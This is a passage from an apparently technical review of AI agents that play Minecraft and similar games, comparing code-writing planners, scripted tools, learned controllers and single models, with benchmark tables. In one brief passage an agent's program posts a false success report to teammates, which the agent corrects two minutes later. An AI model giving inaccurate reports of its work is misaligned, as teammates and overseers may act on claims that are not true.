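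| Controls | Eight survival stages | 20 maps made by players | Model turns per survival stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots, keyboard and mouse | 30.3 | 10.8 | 188 |
| Basic tools | 51.2 | 28.4 | 387 |
| Macro tools | 98.9 | 39.6 | 48 |

Each score comes from a single run per task, but the differences on the survival stages are large. With macro tools, the model nearly completed them all and made about an eighth as many decisions as with basic tools.

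The usual reply is that people rely on routines too. An experienced player doesn't think about which key to press on the way to a tree, and newer versions of Minecraft have a recipe book that lays out the ingredients at a click. On this view, a script that walks or crafts for a language model shouldn't count against the model's planning, just as a person's skill at walking and crafting doesn't count against theirs.

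This is a fair defence of `approach` and `craft`, but it doesn't cover hidden blocks, because players can't see through rock however much they practise. Yi and colleagues gave 30 volunteers the same tools and the same restricted information as the models, and asked them to find diamonds and make a diamond pickaxe. The volunteers succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts and DeepSeek in 11. When DeepSeek had access to the hidden information, it succeeded in all 30. People are therefore better than this model at searching for ore, and the open setting removes the need to search.

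Human routines also carry over to new situations better than these tools do. On Xie and colleagues' player-made maps, which include mazes, puzzles and jumping courses, switching from basic to macro tools raised Claude's score by 11 points and the other three models' scores by less than 4 each. On the six maps that require quick reactions, average scores were 5 or lower with every kind of control.

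Odyssey's recursive skills are a harder case, because they supply decisions as well as movements. A player who has found many diamonds also follows a familiar sequence without working it out again, so using a stored sequence isn't cheating in itself. But the player worked out that sequence by playing, while Liu and colleagues wrote mineDiamond for their agent. An agent that wrote and reused such a program itself would deserve much more credit for the result.

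## Plans written as programs

A planner that writes code can define new functions for later programs to call, whereas GITM's planner could only choose from nine actions that Zhu and colleagues had prepared. A program can also repeat an action until something becomes true, choose between actions according to the inventory, and keep a number in a variable.

The earlier action list for one iron ore had no place for a quantity and no response to a broken pickaxe. A short JavaScript program can include both:

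```javascript
async function getIron(bot, wanted) {
  const deadline = Date.now() + 120000;
  while (count(bot, "raw_iron") < wanted) {
    if (Date.now() > deadline) return "out of time";
    if (bot.health < 8) return "badly hurt";
    if (count(bot, "stone_pickaxe") === 0) {
      await craftItem(bot, "stone_pickaxe", 1);
    }
    await mineBlock(bot, "iron_ore", 1);
  }
  return "done";
}
```

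Here `mineBlock` and `craftItem` are existing primitives, `count` reads the inventory, and the text after `return` goes back to the language model. If a piece of ore falls into lava, the inventory count doesn't rise, so the loop mines another. If the pickaxe breaks, the program makes a new one. The program stops and returns a reason if the agent's health drops below 8 out of 20 or two minutes pass. A planner that writes action lists could make the same decisions, but it would have to query the language model each time, which takes seconds, while the program decides within a single game step.

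### Code as Policies

The practice of writing plans as programs reached games from robotics. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) controlled robots with programs written by Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. The prompt named the functions for finding objects and moving the robot, and gave a few example commands, each as a comment above the code that carries it out. The model received a new command as a comment and wrote the code below it. For "move rightwards until you see the apple", it wrote a loop that moved the robot right until the camera software found an apple, and it set the speed to 0.1 because the command didn't specify one. For a version that was "faster, to the left, and with a banana", it wrote the same loop with the direction reversed, the speed raised to 0.2 and a banana as the target.

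A planner that lists steps in words would turn "move the coke can a bit to the right" into picking up the can, moving a bit right and putting it down. The middle step works only if someone has already built a skill for it. Codex instead wrote code that read the gripper's position and added 0.1 to one coordinate.

The model could also call functions that didn't exist yet. The software searched each program for undefined functions, asked the model to write them, and repeated the process for any undefined functions inside those. On 37 robot-programming problems, the larger Codex model solved 95% this way, compared with 81% when it wrote everything in one piece. The smaller one improved only from 54% to 57%.

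Liang and colleagues compared language-model plans written as code with plans written in words, using a simulated arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls. "New" objects and instructions are ones that didn't appear in the prompt.

| Task | Plan in words | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Several steps, familiar objects and instructions | 86.4% | 97.2% |
| Several steps, new objects | 88.0% | 97.6% |
| Several steps, new objects and instructions | 64.0% | 80.0% |
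| Exact positions, familiar objects and instructions | Not applicable | 89.3% |
| Exact positions, new objects and instructions | Not applicable | 62.0% |

The planner in words couldn't attempt tasks such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, because they require calculated coordinates.

Before running a program, the software rejected any code that imported other libraries or called Python's functions for running text as code. This limits what a program can access but doesn't show that it will do the task. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell in advance whether a program is correct. They also acknowledge that their method assumes every instruction is feasible, so if there is no apple, the loop above never ends on its own.

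### Voyager

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to Minecraft, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to write JavaScript for Mineflayer. The agent's open-ended goal was to discover as many different things as possible, so it first had to choose a task. GPT-4 did this using a prompt called the automatic curriculum, which contained the agent's inventory, health, position and surroundings, the tasks it had completed or failed, and an instruction to choose a next task that wasn't too hard.

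Voyager used a second prompt to have GPT-4 write a function for that task. The prompt included control primitives and five programs from Voyager's skill library, which stores each working program under the embedding of a short description. Voyager then ran the new function and collected feedback. The primitives reported obstacles in the game, such as "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks". The JavaScript interpreter reported errors in the code, such as a request for an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist. GPT-4 changed this to a wooden axe, which players can make from acacia planks.

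A self-verification step then used a separate GPT-4 prompt, containing the task and the agent's state, to check whether the task was complete and suggest a fix if it wasn't. Successful functions went into the library. After four failed rounds, the agent moved on to another task and could return to the failed one later.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the comparison agents. It made its first wooden tool after an average of 6 rounds and its first iron tool after 21, while AutoGPT, the best of the others, needed 92 and 135. Only one of Voyager's three runs made a diamond tool. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the comparison agents were designed for text tasks and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to Minecraft.

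Wang and colleagues tested Voyager with six of its parts removed or changed, one at a time. Choosing tasks at random cut the number of items the agent found by 93%, and removing self-verification cut it by 73%. The agent found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the code as with GPT-3.5. Without the skill library, progress levelled off in the later rounds. Task selection and self-verification would matter just as much to a planner that writes action lists. The experiment didn't vary the use of code itself, so it shows that an agent can play by writing programs, but not that programs work better than a fixed list of actions.

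A second test shows the effect of the library more clearly. Each agent started in a new world with nothing and had to make a given item within 50 rounds. The table gives the average number of rounds and the number of successes out of three attempts.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 19 (3) | 18 (3) | 21 (3) | 18 (3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2) | 30 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) |
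| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1) | 30 (1) | None (0) | 30 (2) |
| AutoGPT | None (0) | None (0) | None (0) | None (0) |

Voyager mostly succeeded without its library but needed more rounds. AutoGPT went from no successes to four when it could use Voyager's programs, which suggests that the programs can help another agent. Each item was attempted only three times, so the individual figures are rough.

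### The Gemini 4 Argon run

The run that defeated the Ender Dragon in October 2026 used the same idea with much less built around it. Faldor and colleagues placed four general-purpose coding agents in a random survival world on Easy difficulty, each with its own character and cloud machine. The agents had Mineflayer, its pathfinding plugin, and one paragraph about the game, which gave the goal, allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, and left the agents to divide the work. They had no curriculum, supplied skill library or hand-written tools. Their general instructions, which were the same in every environment, did ask them to verify results, build reusable tools and record lessons in a shared memory, though.

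An agent acts by writing a JavaScript program, for example one that walks the character to certain coordinates and mines every iron ore within 16 blocks. It gets back text with the character's position, health and inventory, and any error. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, or about 670 game steps at 20 steps a second, without a new decision by the language model.

The team wrote 2,783 programs and defeated the dragon 27 hours and 14 minutes after the first one. These are the main stages:

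| Time into the run | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | One agent proposes a division of labour in the game's chat |
| 1 h 42 min | The team lights a portal to the Nether, a second dimension with materials it needs |
| About 5 h 30 min | It has 15 ender pearls in a shared chest |
| 10 h 46 min | It has an estimate of the stronghold's location |
| 13 h 17 min | It opens the portal to the End, where the dragon lives |
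| About 21 h | An agent works out how to reach the crystals that heal the dragon |
| 27 h 14 min | The dragon dies |

The characters died 605 times, about once for every five programs, mostly to monsters. The dragon caused 69 of the deaths. The team attacked it for hours without destroying the ten crystals, which stand on tall pillars and kept restoring its health. Then one agent pointed this out and proposed climbing beside each pillar on a stack of dirt and punching the crystal. The team destroyed all ten and killed the dragon 39 minutes later.

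Each character had a program running only about 40% of the time. The rest of the time, its agent was reading results, thinking or writing the next program while the game continued. The agents partly covered these gaps with code that kept running between programs, such as a loop that keeps a character afloat in water. Faldor and colleagues sort the deaths by cause, so it is unclear how many happened during these gaps.

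The four agents made about 24,000 model calls, which Faldor and colleagues estimate would cost about $520 at the introductory public price.

### How a program located the stronghold

The portal to the End is inside a stronghold, an underground structure that can be more than a kilometre away. Mineflayer can search only the blocks that the server has sent, so it couldn't find a portal that far away. But an item called an Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold when thrown. An agent called janesick threw two eyes from different places, worked out the direction of each, and calculated where the two lines crossed.

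The program threw the eye and recorded its position every 50 milliseconds, once per game step, for up to 4.5 seconds. Let (x₁, z₁) be the starting point of the first line on the map and (u₁, w₁) its direction, with the same symbols for the second line. The lines cross where

x₁ + t₁u₁ = x₂ + t₂u₂

z₁ + t₁w₁ = z₂ + t₂w₂.

The only unknowns are t₁ and t₂, the distances along each line, so two equations are enough to find them. The first line started at (17.5, −164.5) with direction (0.324, −0.946), and the lines crossed about 1,280 metres along it, at (432, −1376). The portal room was at (463, −1406), 43 metres from that point. The program also checked that the lines weren't almost parallel, because a tiny error in the direction of nearly parallel lines moves their crossing point a long way.

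None of GITM's nine actions could have read the eye's position or solved the equations. A language model that received a new observation only every few seconds would also have missed most of the flight.

### How programs fail

In the Gemini run, 22% of programs, or about 610, ended in an error. The agent can see from an error that something went wrong, but several faults specific to code can occur without raising one.

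**Misused libraries** are a common source of errors. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes called functions that Voyager's primitives didn't include, and tended to use cobblestone as furnace fuel, which the game doesn't accept. A program can also use a real function wrongly. Most Mineflayer actions take time, and without the word `await`, the next line runs while the character is still walking. The `getIron` program above could fail in a similar way if it counted the wrong item. Since version 1.17 of the game, iron ore has dropped raw_iron, so if the program counted iron_ore, the total would never rise and the program would keep mining until the deadline.

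Libraries also have quirks. Nineteen minutes into the Gemini run, an agent called gyldenia told the others about a Mineflayer quirk that affected crafting and gave them a workaround. The team put the workaround into a helper function, which the four agents used in a total of 655 programs. The agents kept 42 such helper functions available between programs.

**Unguarded branches** produce false reports. Suppose a program walks to a chest, puts twelve eyes in it, and then announces in the chat that they are safe. If the walk ends early without raising an error and no condition checks the chest, the program still makes the announcement. In the Gemini run, a program by the agent auratian announced a success that hadn't happened. The model had written the announcement before the program ran, so the message showed only that the program had reached that line. Two minutes later auratian corrected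 it, writing that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch". Teammates could have acted on the false report in the meantime.

Timeouts leave a job half done. In the Gemini run, the agent set a time limit for each program, with a default of 60 seconds. A program that reaches the limit returns no final result, and its character may be underwater or in an unfinished tunnel. A deadline inside the program helps only if the program reaches the code that checks it. `getIron` checks the time between blocks, so if `mineBlock` gets stuck on the way to the ore, the check never runs. A longer limit allows longer jobs, but it also lets a bad program run longer before the agent can replace it.

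**Stale processes** are programs that keep running after the agent has stopped waiting for them. JavaScript has no general way to cancel such a program from outside. If an agent's walk to the village times out and it then starts a mining program, both may try to steer the same character. The agents wrote a counter that makes leftover code stop itself, and 1,519 programs refer to it, more than half of the total. A simple version takes only a few lines:

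```javascript
global.run = (global.run || 0) + 1;
const myRun = global.run;
while (global.run === myRun) {
  // do a little work, then check again
}
```

Each program adds one to a shared number and stores the result. When a newer program starts, the shared number no longer matches the one the older program stored, so the older program's loop ends. A program that never checks the number keeps running.

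Stored values can also become outdated. The stronghold program hard-codes the starting point and direction of the first throw. This was fine for a single use, but an agent that reused the code in another world would get a wrong location and no error message. Voyager's prompt included an instruction to write generic, reusable functions, which was meant to prevent this. The self-verification step that controlled what entered Voyager's library also made mistakes, sometimes failing to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

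Later work in robotics has tried to restrict programs or check them before they run. *Code as Agent Harness*, a 2026 survey, describes Code-BT, which converts generated programs into behaviour trees, a more restricted format for controlling robots and game characters. It also covers a project in which language models predict what robot code would do without running it.

### The limits of the run, and a rival with 37 tools

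Faldor and colleagues list several limits of their work. Mineflayer gave the agents the locations of hidden blocks and the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase, and the agents used the dragon's state to work out rules for the fight. A human player would have to infer this information from the screen or couldn't know it at all. The agents also played on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill.

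The model had also learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer in training. The agents could search the web, but none of their programs or chat messages refers to a web source. The run therefore doesn't show how well such an agent would play a game that its training didn't cover.

It was also a single run. Faldor and colleagues describe it as the first launch they tried, so they didn't pick the best of many attempts. But a setup that works only 20% of the time could also succeed on its first try, so one success is weak evidence of reliability.

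A month earlier, a community project called Mine AI MCP had also defeated the dragon. According to Faldor and colleagues, it used a single agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which played on Normal difficulty and called 37 high-level Minecraft tools. A different package, Fundamental Labs' *Minecraft Client*, offers ready-made tools such as mineResource, craftItems and smeltItem. With tools like these, the planner picks a name and fills in arguments, much as GITM's does, and people have already handled the details of the library.

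The two runs are hard to rank because the Claude agent faced stronger monsters and had no teammates, while the Gemini agents had to write and debug everything above Mineflayer. The models also differed, and neither result includes a success rate. Together, the runs show that an agent can finish the game without writing its own programs if people supply good enough tools, and that a recent model can write enough of those tools itself. Faldor and colleagues also cite a project in which a planner and a separate model for choosing actions won on Peaceful difficulty in a fixed world chosen for speedruns, two choices that remove much of the game's difficulty.

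### Whether code is the better target

The usual argument for code is that it can express more, and the stronghold program and the tasks in Liang and colleagues' tests that required exact positions are good evidence for this. But a designer could have given a planner one tool that throws an eye and returns its direction, and another that does the geometry. Code lets the planner make such tools when it needs them, without a person having to foresee the need. Liang and colleagues' other tasks give a more direct comparison because both planners could attempt them, and code was ahead by 10 to 16 points. These tests used blocks on a table and a model from 2022, so the size of that lead may not carry over to Minecraft.

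A program can check for events at the speed of the game, but only those the model wrote checks for. If no line tests for lava, the character can walk into it while the program is still running. A planner that calls the language model again after every action is slower, but it can respond to events that no check covers.

Another argument for writing plans as programs is that language models are trained on a great deal of code and so write it well. How well depends on the model. In the robot-programming test, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters solved 3% of the problems, or 5% when it could call functions and define them later, while the version with 175 billion solved 68%, or 84% with that option. Voyager also performed better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. For a small model, choosing from a list of finished skills, as Odyssey's planner does, may well be safer. The library matters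 too, because a model's training data is likely to include many programs for Mineflayer and few or none for a new game's interface.

Designers who favour code also expect an agent that writes its own tools to do better than one that has to use theirs. Evidence for this comes from NetHack, a dungeon game played through a text terminal. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes an interface that Kenny spent months building by hand for language models, but the models struggled with it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote its own interface, including helper code, and won on its third attempt. Kenny didn't write or read any of the code. The model was also much newer than those Kenny had tried in January, so the interface may account for only part of the improvement.

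The hardest objection to writing plans as programs is that the code depends on an interface that can find objects and carry out commands reliably. *Beyond NL2Code*, a 2026 survey of code generation, describes grounding as the main bottleneck in controlling robots, because code is made of discrete symbols, while a robot's movements are continuous and partly random. Minecraft played through Mineflayer is close to the best case for code, because the world consists of whole blocks, the library reports their names and coordinates exactly, and a command to dig one usually works. Without such a library, code can still press keys on a schedule, but a line like `mineBlock(bot, "iron_ore", 1)` needs something that can find the ore on the screen and steer the character to it.

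## Learned controllers and models that press the keys themselves

A learned controller can do the finding and steering where there is no library like Mineflayer. OpenAI's VPT chose its inputs from recent images alone, but a goal-conditioned controller takes a goal as well:

aₜ ~ π(a | oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ, g)

Here oₜ₋ₖ to oₜ are the most recent images, g is the goal, π is the probability the network gives to each possible input, and aₜ is the key press or mouse movement it picks at step t. In the same forest, the network should hold the left mouse button if the goal is "chop a tree" and walk on if it is "find a cow".

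### Instructions the controller doesn't know

A hand-written primitive returns an error when called with an item that doesn't exist, but a network produces key presses for any instruction. The instruction has to resemble those in the network's training data, and the network has to recognise the target on the screen. If either condition fails, the character still moves, but the planner gets no error message.

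In *TaskFrame*, Wang, Pu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the goal matters in their Minecraft agent of the same name, which has a planner and a controller. They changed only the goal that the controller received. The character held an iron sword and had 400 game steps, or 20 seconds, to kill one of four cows, sheep, pigs or zombies standing two to six blocks away.

| Goal given to the controller | Success rate |
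|---|---|
| The correct goal | 51% |
| The correct goal, but the planner hadn't seen the scene | 31% |
| An empty goal | 25% |
| The goal of another task, such as mining | 13% |

The controller sometimes succeeded with an empty goal because any of the animals counted as a target. It did worse with a wrong goal than with no goal, so it acts on its instruction even when the instruction makes no sense in the scene.

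The controller's training data came from about 100 hours of play by VPT's contractors. The character walks forward in 35.4% of the frames, but combat makes up only 3.2% of the segments, so Wang and colleagues showed the network combat segments six times as often. They also left out all frames with an open inventory or crafting menu, so an instruction such as "craft a stone pickaxe" would probably fail, however clear the wording.

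*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a similar limit in the team's earlier agent, SIMA 1, which learned language from scratch and so could follow only instructions within the vocabulary of its annotated training games.

### From skill names to hidden states

Designers have tried several kinds of goal. They differ mainly in how much the controller still has to work out for itself.

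| Agent | What the planner passes down | What the controller has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Plan4MC (2023) | The name of a learned skill | Which object to use and how to reach it |
| STEVE-1 (2023) | A short text | What the words mean, which object fits them and how to reach it |
| ROCKET-1 (2024) | A marked region of the image and a type of interaction | How to reach the marked object and act on it |
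| TaskFrame (2026) | Numbers from inside the planner's network | What the numbers imply for the current scene |

Plan4MC learns basic skills by reinforcement learning, and its planner puts them in order. Because the planner chooses skills from a fixed list, it can't misphrase their names, but a goal outside the list requires training a new skill. STEVE-1 instead takes text instructions and converts them into embeddings, so an unfamiliar wording can still work if its embedding is close to that of a familiar one. However, the text can leave the target ambiguous, since "chop a tree" doesn't specify which tree.

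In ROCKET-1, a vision-language model marks an object in the image, tracking software follows it from frame to frame, and the planner adds what to do with it, such as mining or attacking. The controller no longer has to connect the word "oak" with a shape on the screen. The system can't mark ore it hasn't found yet, so searching remains a problem.

*3A-VLA* (2026), which introduces a competing model, reports results for both controllers on a benchmark of more than 800 short Minecraft tasks. STEVE-1 succeeded in 3.9% of attempts at combat tasks and ROCKET-1 in 27.9%. On tasks that involve menus, STEVE-1 succeeded in 3.2% of attempts and ROCKET-1 failed. The type of goal can't fully explain the difference in combat, because ROCKET-1 is also much larger, listed at 72 billion parameters to STEVE-1's 248 million.

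### TaskFrame's hidden goals

TaskFrame's planner, a 9-billion-parameter vision-language model, runs once per task. It reads the request and one image of the scene, then writes an ordered list of short instructions with a special marker after each one. The controller's g is the planner's hidden state at a marker, meaning the numbers inside the network at that point, which depend on the instruction, the image, the overall request and the earlier steps in the list. The controller never receives the text of the instructions.

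At every game step, the controller reads the current g, the images from about the last second and its own recent actions. It then outputs up to four keys, up to two mouse buttons and a camera turn. The planner is slow, but it runs outside this loop, so it doesn't delay the character.

Wang and colleagues first trained the planner to imitate annotated plans, then used reinforcement learning to improve the order of the steps. For plans of the right length, the reward for order is

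0.8 × D + 0.2 × C.

D is the share of necessary orderings that the plan respects, such as collecting logs before making planks. C measures how well the plan matches the recorded order where either order would work, as with coal and iron ore. On 250 questions about ordering, imitation raised the planner's accuracy from 23.2% to 38.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 40.0%, which is three more correct answers. A random order scores 19.8%. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general-purpose model without this training, scored 46.8%.

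To compare hidden states with text, the researchers had several versions predict what human players did next in 50 recorded clips. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and extra key presses.

| Version | F1 for keys | F1 for mouse buttons | Camera error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller with an empty goal | 0.16 | 0.32 | 6.8° |
| Planner outputs the actions itself | 0.21 | 0.38 | 6.6° |
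| Planner passes text to the controller | 0.24 | 0.45 | 5.9° |
| Planner passes hidden states to the controller | 0.27 | 0.49 | 5.6° |
| Controller gets the annotated instructions | 0.29 | 0.52 | 5.4° |

The hidden states did slightly better than text, but some or all of the gain could come from joint training. The full system's planner and controller were trained together, whereas the text version's controller was not trained on the planner's output. The test also used recorded play, so a version's mistakes did not affect the situations it faced next. Replacing the planner's instructions with the annotated ones helped only a little, which suggests that most of the remaining error comes from the controller.

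In the running game, TaskFrame scored 51% on the combat tasks, compared with 31% for JARVIS-VLA, a single 7-billion-parameter model that outputs keys directly, and 13% for STEVE-1. TaskFrame also mined its target in 96% of attempts when the character stood in a chamber made of the target block. When the character had to find stone first, TaskFrame failed every time, while JARVIS-VLA succeeded in 17% of attempts. The controller's input covers only one second of play, and a search lasts much longer.

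TaskFrame also can't detect when it has finished a sub-goal. Something outside the agent has to switch the controller to the next instruction, and the planner doesn't write a new plan after a failure. Each test in the running game used a single short instruction, so the tests don't show whether the agent could follow a whole plan for making an iron pickaxe.

### A matched test of planner and controller

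Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, kept text instructions as the controller's goals. Their controller is based on DreamerV3, the system that learned to find diamonds without data from human play. Besides an action, the controller outputs a probability that the current instruction is complete. When it signals completion, the planner sends the next instruction.

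The training data came from the controller's own play. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, labeled stretches of up to 20 steps with a short instruction that would have led to the same actions. The controller then learned to repeat those actions when given that instruction, while still learning from the game's rewards. Tang and colleagues trained one controller for each of seven environments, which took 23 hours on average with four graphics processors.

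They then compared the combination with each half alone, using the same images and possible actions. GPT-4o was also the planner in these runs.

| Environment | Controller alone | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o and controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 809 | 670 | 891 |
| Minecraft, diamond task | 8.2 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Crafter | 12.6 | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| Finding goals in 3D mazes | 67 | 56 | 76 |
| Overcooked, cooperative cooking | 170.2 | 180.4 | 193.2 |
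| Pico Park, cooperative puzzles | 30.7 | 50.3 | 70.1 |
| MindCraft, cooperation in Minecraft | 40.0 | 50.2 | 70.2 |

The combination did best in every test. The Minecraft figures are total rewards for milestones such as logs and pickaxes, so they don't show how often an agent found a diamond. Two earlier agents designed for Minecraft, Voyager and JARVIS-1, scored slightly higher on the same measure (11.8 and 12.3), though these two didn't use the same observations and actions.

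GPT-4o had no practice with the controls, which could explain some of its poor results when it acted alone. Tang and colleagues therefore trained a 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen-VL-2.5, to output the actions itself. It scored 10.1 in Minecraft and 581 on the Atari games, compared with 11.1 and 878 when the same model, untrained, planned for the controller. Both models are now old, so a newer one might lose less by acting alone.

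The instructions helped because of their meaning. Training with random strings as instructions gave a Minecraft score of 8.3, about the same as with no instructions. Instructions from a fixed template gave 9.9, and instructions written by the vision-language model gave 11.1.

People judged that the controller followed between 86% and 97% of new instructions, depending on the environment and the planner. Most failures came from vague instructions such as "explore a bit more", the kind of step that GITM's `explore` action also can't execute. The controller could handle instructions of 2 to 50 words. Single-word instructions didn't carry enough meaning, and with 100-word instructions the controller stopped at the right time in only about 55% of cases.

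The planner and controller ran at the same time, so the character never stood still waiting for an instruction. In Minecraft, this allowed 37.5 game steps a second, compared with 13.4 when the controller had to wait. However, instructions arrived about 51 steps late on average, which is two and a half seconds of normal play. The controller can keep following its previous instruction in the meantime, but a cow can wander off before the new one arrives.

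### Single models from pixels to keys

SIMA 2, which the SIMA Team built on a small Gemini model, receives the game's picture and writes text that a program converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. It has no separate controller. The model produces reasoning, conversation and actions in the same output and chooses which to produce at each point.

Most of the agent's training data are recordings of people playing seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Satisfactory and Valheim, and three research environments. In some recordings, one person watched and gave instructions while another played, so the instructions came before the actions. By contrast, a player who describes a recording afterwards may describe something they hadn't intended. Because people don't speak their reasoning aloud as they play, a larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to a small set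 of good examples. Some of these examples contain moments when the character does nothing, to teach the agent to stop when it has finished. Training also included ordinary Gemini data, which kept the model from losing its general abilities.

The SIMA Team then trained SIMA 2 with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results it could check with a program or a known answer. The team also had Gemini models invent tasks in an unfamiliar environment and score SIMA 2's attempts, and the agent learned new skills from this without human examples.

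SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players in the games it trained on, when started from situations outside the training data. The human scores may understate what people can do, because players had the same time limits as the agent, some only three seconds, and often ran out of time. SIMA 2 nearly matched people at interacting with things and handling objects, but it was clearly behind in gathering resources and combat, two skills that any plan for a diamond pickaxe depends on.

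The model behind *3A-VLA* also outputs keys directly, but it practises describing the scene during training. It has 7 billion parameters and learned from about 50 hours of Minecraft play. In addition to the next action, it had to predict two simplified descriptions:

- **The intention:** a few keywords in place of a long instruction. "Find a way to quickly enter the safe zone to escape the hazard zone" becomes "waypoint, safezone".
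- **The scene:** an 8 by 8 grid over the image, with each cell marked as containing a person, a vehicle, cover, an item or something else.

Other software produced these descriptions automatically. On a set of Minecraft tasks, the model succeeded in 24.6% of attempts without them, 30.2% with the keywords, 30.6% with the grid and 36.5% with both. Replacing the descriptions with long written reasoning and image captions gave 32.3%. Success rose to 40.4% when weights the model learned gave more influence to examples in which the two descriptions agreed.

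The model doesn't need to write the descriptions while playing. When it output the action first and stopped, it took 1.1 seconds per decision. Writing the keywords first took 1.3 seconds and made no real difference to success (39.9%). Writing both first took 3.2 seconds and lowered success to 37.6%. The descriptions seem to have taught the model during training what to pay attention to.

Even 1.1 seconds is 22 game steps, so the model chooses several actions at a time. A version that discarded three quarters of the image data needed only 0.3 seconds and succeeded almost as often. The model's main limits are that it sees one image at a time, has no memory and can't make long plans. On the full benchmark of more than 800 tasks, it succeeded in about a third of attempts.

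### General-purpose models at the keyboard

SIMA 2 and the 3A-VLA model were trained on recorded play. Large commercial models can also operate a keyboard and mouse without such training, and two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well they play this way.

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including a Minecraft clone, and paused the game while the model was thinking. Five models played each game twice, once with raw keys and mouse clicks and once with named actions such as `move_forward()`, which a program translated into a fixed key press. Each model's progress towards the target differed by at most 1.8 percentage points between the two sets of controls. Progress typically varied by about one point when two of the models repeated the whole benchmark ten times, so named actions made almost no difference.

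An action such as `move_forward()` replaces the key press for walking, but the model still has to choose when to walk and for how long. GITM's `approach` script controls both the timing and the duration.

Named actions did help with longer histories. When the model saw its last two rounds of play as well as the current image, progress rose slightly with named actions, from 30.0% to 30.6%, and fell with raw inputs, from 30.3% to 28.7%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a history of key presses is hard to interpret. The best model they tested completed 21.2% of the tasks, while a person who had never played the games completed 55.3% and a practised player 77.1%. Each human score comes from a single player, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

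LiveCraft, the Minecraft benchmark from Xie and colleagues, tested newer models in a game that kept running between inputs. Using screenshots, keyboard and mouse, none of the four models completed any of the 29 main tasks. They did best with stone tools and food, where two passed 76.9% of the checks. None passed more than 20% of the checks on iron tools, diamonds or the Nether. On average, 14 to 44 seconds of game time went by between inputs, long enough for a monster to kill a character that stands still.

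Pausing the game while the model was thinking cut deaths from 10.5 to 5.7 per hour of game time, but the models still didn't complete any of the eight survival stages. Reaction time was therefore not the only obstacle. To find the others, Xie and colleagues kept the game paused and changed what the model saw and how it acted. The "basic" tools mentioned earlier carry out local actions, such as mining one block. These are the average scores of the four models on the survival stages, out of 100:

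| | Keyboard and mouse | Basic tools |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 24.2 | 25.7 |
| Text description of the surroundings | 38.4 | 68.1 |

Better control tools hardly helped models that had only screenshots, because the models still had to find their targets in the image. With a text description, the same tools added 30 points on average, but GLM 5.3 Flash gained nothing from them. Claude Opus 5.5 was another exception, doing no better with text than with screenshots when it used the keyboard. Each score comes from a single run per stage.

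A language model sorted the 64 screenshot runs on these stages by their main cause of failure. It attributed 23 to the playing model giving up, 15 to poor control, 14 to getting lost, 10 to death, 2 to slowness and none to missing knowledge of the game. This suggests that the playing models knew what to do at this level but couldn't get the character to do it.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the lowest overall score with screenshots, mostly because it stopped early. It chose to end all 16 of its screenshot runs on the survival stages after 5 to 56 of the 120 minutes allowed. With the tools that automate most of the work, it used the full ten hours of the long task and scored about as well as the others, so its screenshot scores are a poor guide to how well it can steer. The early stopping may also depend on the setup, since Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, published a 141-hour Minecraft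 test of the same model in September 2026, also with ordinary computer control.

### Whether one model should do everything

One argument for a single model is that written instructions leave out details the controller may need. If a planner sees two oaks, one with a zombie behind it, and writes "chop the oak", the controller may choose the wrong tree. A longer instruction could mention the zombie, but the planner can't describe everything it sees and doesn't know in advance which details will matter. Separate parts are also harder to correct. If the character dies, training can adjust the controller, but it can't easily trace the mistake back through the written instruction to the planner. A single model needs no written instruction between planning and acting, because the same network sees the zombie and presses the keys.

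TaskFrame's results offer some support for this. Success in combat fell from 51% to 31% when the planner hadn't seen the scene, even though the controller could see it and the instruction was correct. The planner's hidden state evidently contained information that the instruction lacked. But the controller had always trained with a planner that could see the scene, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar input. SIMA 2 is a clearer example. A user can draw a tree on a picture of the game and ask the agent to find one and do something suitable with it, and the agent chops one down. A sketch can also mark a route or place that would be tedious to describe in words.

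The main argument for a separate controller is speed, which is why designers split planning from control. A single model has to be small, choose many actions in advance, or let the game run on while it computes. With a separate controller, the large model has more time to plan. Small size can also limit a single model's reasoning. The SIMA Team built SIMA 2 on one of the smaller Gemini models and connects it to larger ones for harder reasoning, which brings back a planner above the model that presses the keys.

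The comparison by Tang and colleagues is the most direct evidence for separating planning from control, since the combined system beat each half alone in all seven environments. It doesn't include a single-model agent trained on as much play as SIMA 2, so it can't show which design would do better with equal resources. TaskFrame's combat result against JARVIS-VLA also favours separation, but the two systems differ in training data as well as design.

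Separating the planner from the controller also lets developers replace one without the other. Tang and colleagues paired four planners with the same Minecraft controller without retraining it, and the scores ranged from 9.7 to 11.7. DEPS kept its planner and changed the controller. With a single model, improving the planning requires retraining the whole system.

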